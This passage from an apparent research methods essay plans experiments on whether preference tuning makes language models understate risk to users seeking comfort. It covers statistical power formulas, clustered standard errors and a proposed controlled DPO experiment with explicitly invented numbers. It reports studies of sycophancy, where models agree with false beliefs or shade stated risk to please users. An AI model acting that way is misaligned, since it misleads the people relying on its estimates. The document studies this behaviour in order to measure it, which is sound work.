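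Firmer answers alone can produce a difference in differences. If a base model estimates a 40% risk for neutral users and 30% for those who want comfort, doubling the log-odds changes these estimates to 31% and 16%. The gap grows by about 5 points even though nothing rewarded reassurance. Testing high-risk cases as well would reveal this, because firmer answers would raise those estimates.

The table also assumes that the base model already shows any habit it acquired in pretraining, but it may not. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used paired prompts to measure 32 cognitive biases in two models, OLMo and T5. On one version of the test for belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, T5 scored −0.03 before instruction tuning and 0.50 afterwards, on a scale from −1 to 1. A difference in differences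 would attribute that whole change to tuning. But when the researchers tuned each model on the other's instruction data, the overall pattern of biases depended more on the base model than on the data. They suggest that tuning brings out tendencies that pretraining left hidden. If so, subtracting the base model's shift would not remove those tendencies, because the base model doesn't show them yet.

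The reward model's column is useful only if its scores predict a language model's behavior. Shapira and colleagues checked this for agreement with false beliefs. Using answers from a separate model, they sorted prompts by whether agreeing or correcting scored higher on average. Then they had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest, a method called best-of-N. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The same method could test how selecting answers by reward changes stated risk, without training a model. A researcher would compare the average risk stated in single answers with the average in the highest-scoring answers, for both neutral and comfort-seeking prompts.

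### How many scenarios are enough?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. It works equally well for two versions of a prompt:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest effect that the researcher wants to detect, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true effect varies between scenarios. The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ describe the randomness in a model's answers to each version, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of times the researcher asks each. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size $\delta$), the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty in preference tuning.)

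If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, the large bracket equals 64. Detecting a 2-point effect then takes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 64}{2^2} \approx 126$$

pairs, each from a different scenario. Detecting a 1-point effect would take four times as many.

A difference in differences contains noise from both models. If their paired differences each have a standard deviation of 8 and are uncorrelated, the variance doubles and the experiment needs about 252 scenarios. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5, the number falls back to 126. The experiment should therefore use the same scenarios for both models.

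Asking each prompt several times reduces the number of scenarios needed. Suppose that 28 of the 64 units of variance come from real differences between scenarios and 36 from randomness in the answers. Asking every prompt four times reduces the 36 to 9, so 73 scenarios are enough. No amount of repetition would bring the number below 55. Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, removes the randomness but can hide the effect. If fear raises the chance of a "low risk" answer from 60% to 90%, the model at temperature zero answers "low risk" every time in both versions.

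Repeated answers and reworded versions of one scenario also don't count as new scenarios. As *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns, treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. The remedy is to add up the deviations within each scenario before squaring them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i (d_{ic} - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

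where $d_{ic}$ is the $i$-th paired difference in scenario $c$ and $\bar{d}$ is the overall average. If each scenario appears in six wordings and their differences have a correlation of 0.5, the 126 pairs become 441, from about 74 scenarios. On one set of reading questions, where many questions shared a passage, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

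Studies that follow a model through several training stages can use a mixed-effects model to estimate both the variation between scenarios and the differences between stages. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends checking this against the clustered formula, because the simplest mixed-effects model assumes that answers are equally correlated in every scenario.

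Testing more scenarios can't compensate for using a single training run. If repeated runs on the same data produce models whose stated risks differ by a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of at least 2.1 points, however many scenarios the researcher tests. With five runs on each side, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. Itzhak and colleagues used three runs per combination for this reason.

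### The decisive experiment

The most direct test would tune several copies of one model on preference data that differ only in how much they reward cautious wording, then give every copy the same paired prompts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), one of two existing experiments that come close, changed only the preference dataset used in DPO. The model gave confident wrong answers to 7.32% of questions after training on one dataset and 7.72% after training on the other. But the datasets differ in topics, answers and raters, so the small gap can't be traced to any one feature.

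*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) had much tighter control. It trained copies of a model by reinforcement learning, with scoring rules that emphasised or suppressed a single value. For 19 of 20 values chosen for their strong link to sycophancy, emphasising the value made the model agree inappropriately more often than neutral scoring did. Twenty values chosen at random had mixed effects. Emphasising "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, and emphasising "clinical precision" produced less. So the content of a reward can raise or lower sycophancy. However, none of these rules specifically rewarded cautious wording, and the paper measured agreement, not stated risk.

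A version for stated risk could start from one SFT checkpoint and a set of answers that all give the correct probability. The researchers would write a plain and a cautious version of each answer, use RATE's double rewriting to limit other differences, and add a neutral sentence to the plain version to match the length. They would then set how often the cautious version wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 75% of comparisons means a reward advantage of 1.1, and winning 25% means an equal disadvantage. Every copy of the checkpoint would also train on the same set of pairs in which the more accurate answer wins.

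With a true risk of 19%, the results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

| How often the cautious version wins | Neutral prompt | Comfort-seeking prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 19% | 18% |
| 75% | 27% | 26% |
| 25% | 13% | 12% |
| 25% if the user wants comfort, otherwise 50% | 19% | 10% |

Both versions of every training answer gave the same correct probability, so these changes would show that rewarding wording had altered the stated risk. If every copy still gave 19% and only the phrasing changed, the cautious wording would be just a difference in style. The paired prompts alone would detect only the pattern in the last row, so the researchers would also need to compare the copies' overall estimates.

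The 50% copy is a placebo, since its labels on wording are random. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used a similar control, a sham DPO run with the same number of training updates but no coherent preference. Hedges, warnings and referrals each need their own set of copies, because rewarding one may affect stated risk differently from rewarding another. The researchers should also check for side effects such as sycophancy, since Lamparth and colleagues found that changing one reward can strengthen a different bias.

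Such an experiment would show what a reward of known size does, but not whether real raters give one. To test that, researchers would ask people to judge the same pairs of answers. Some should judge answers to their own questions, because Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves. Suppose people choose the cautious version 57% of the time. That corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.28, about a quarter of that in the 75% copy. If the effect is roughly proportional, training on their choices would raise the stated risk by about 2 points instead of 8. Detecting such a small shift could require all 126 scenarios and several training runs.
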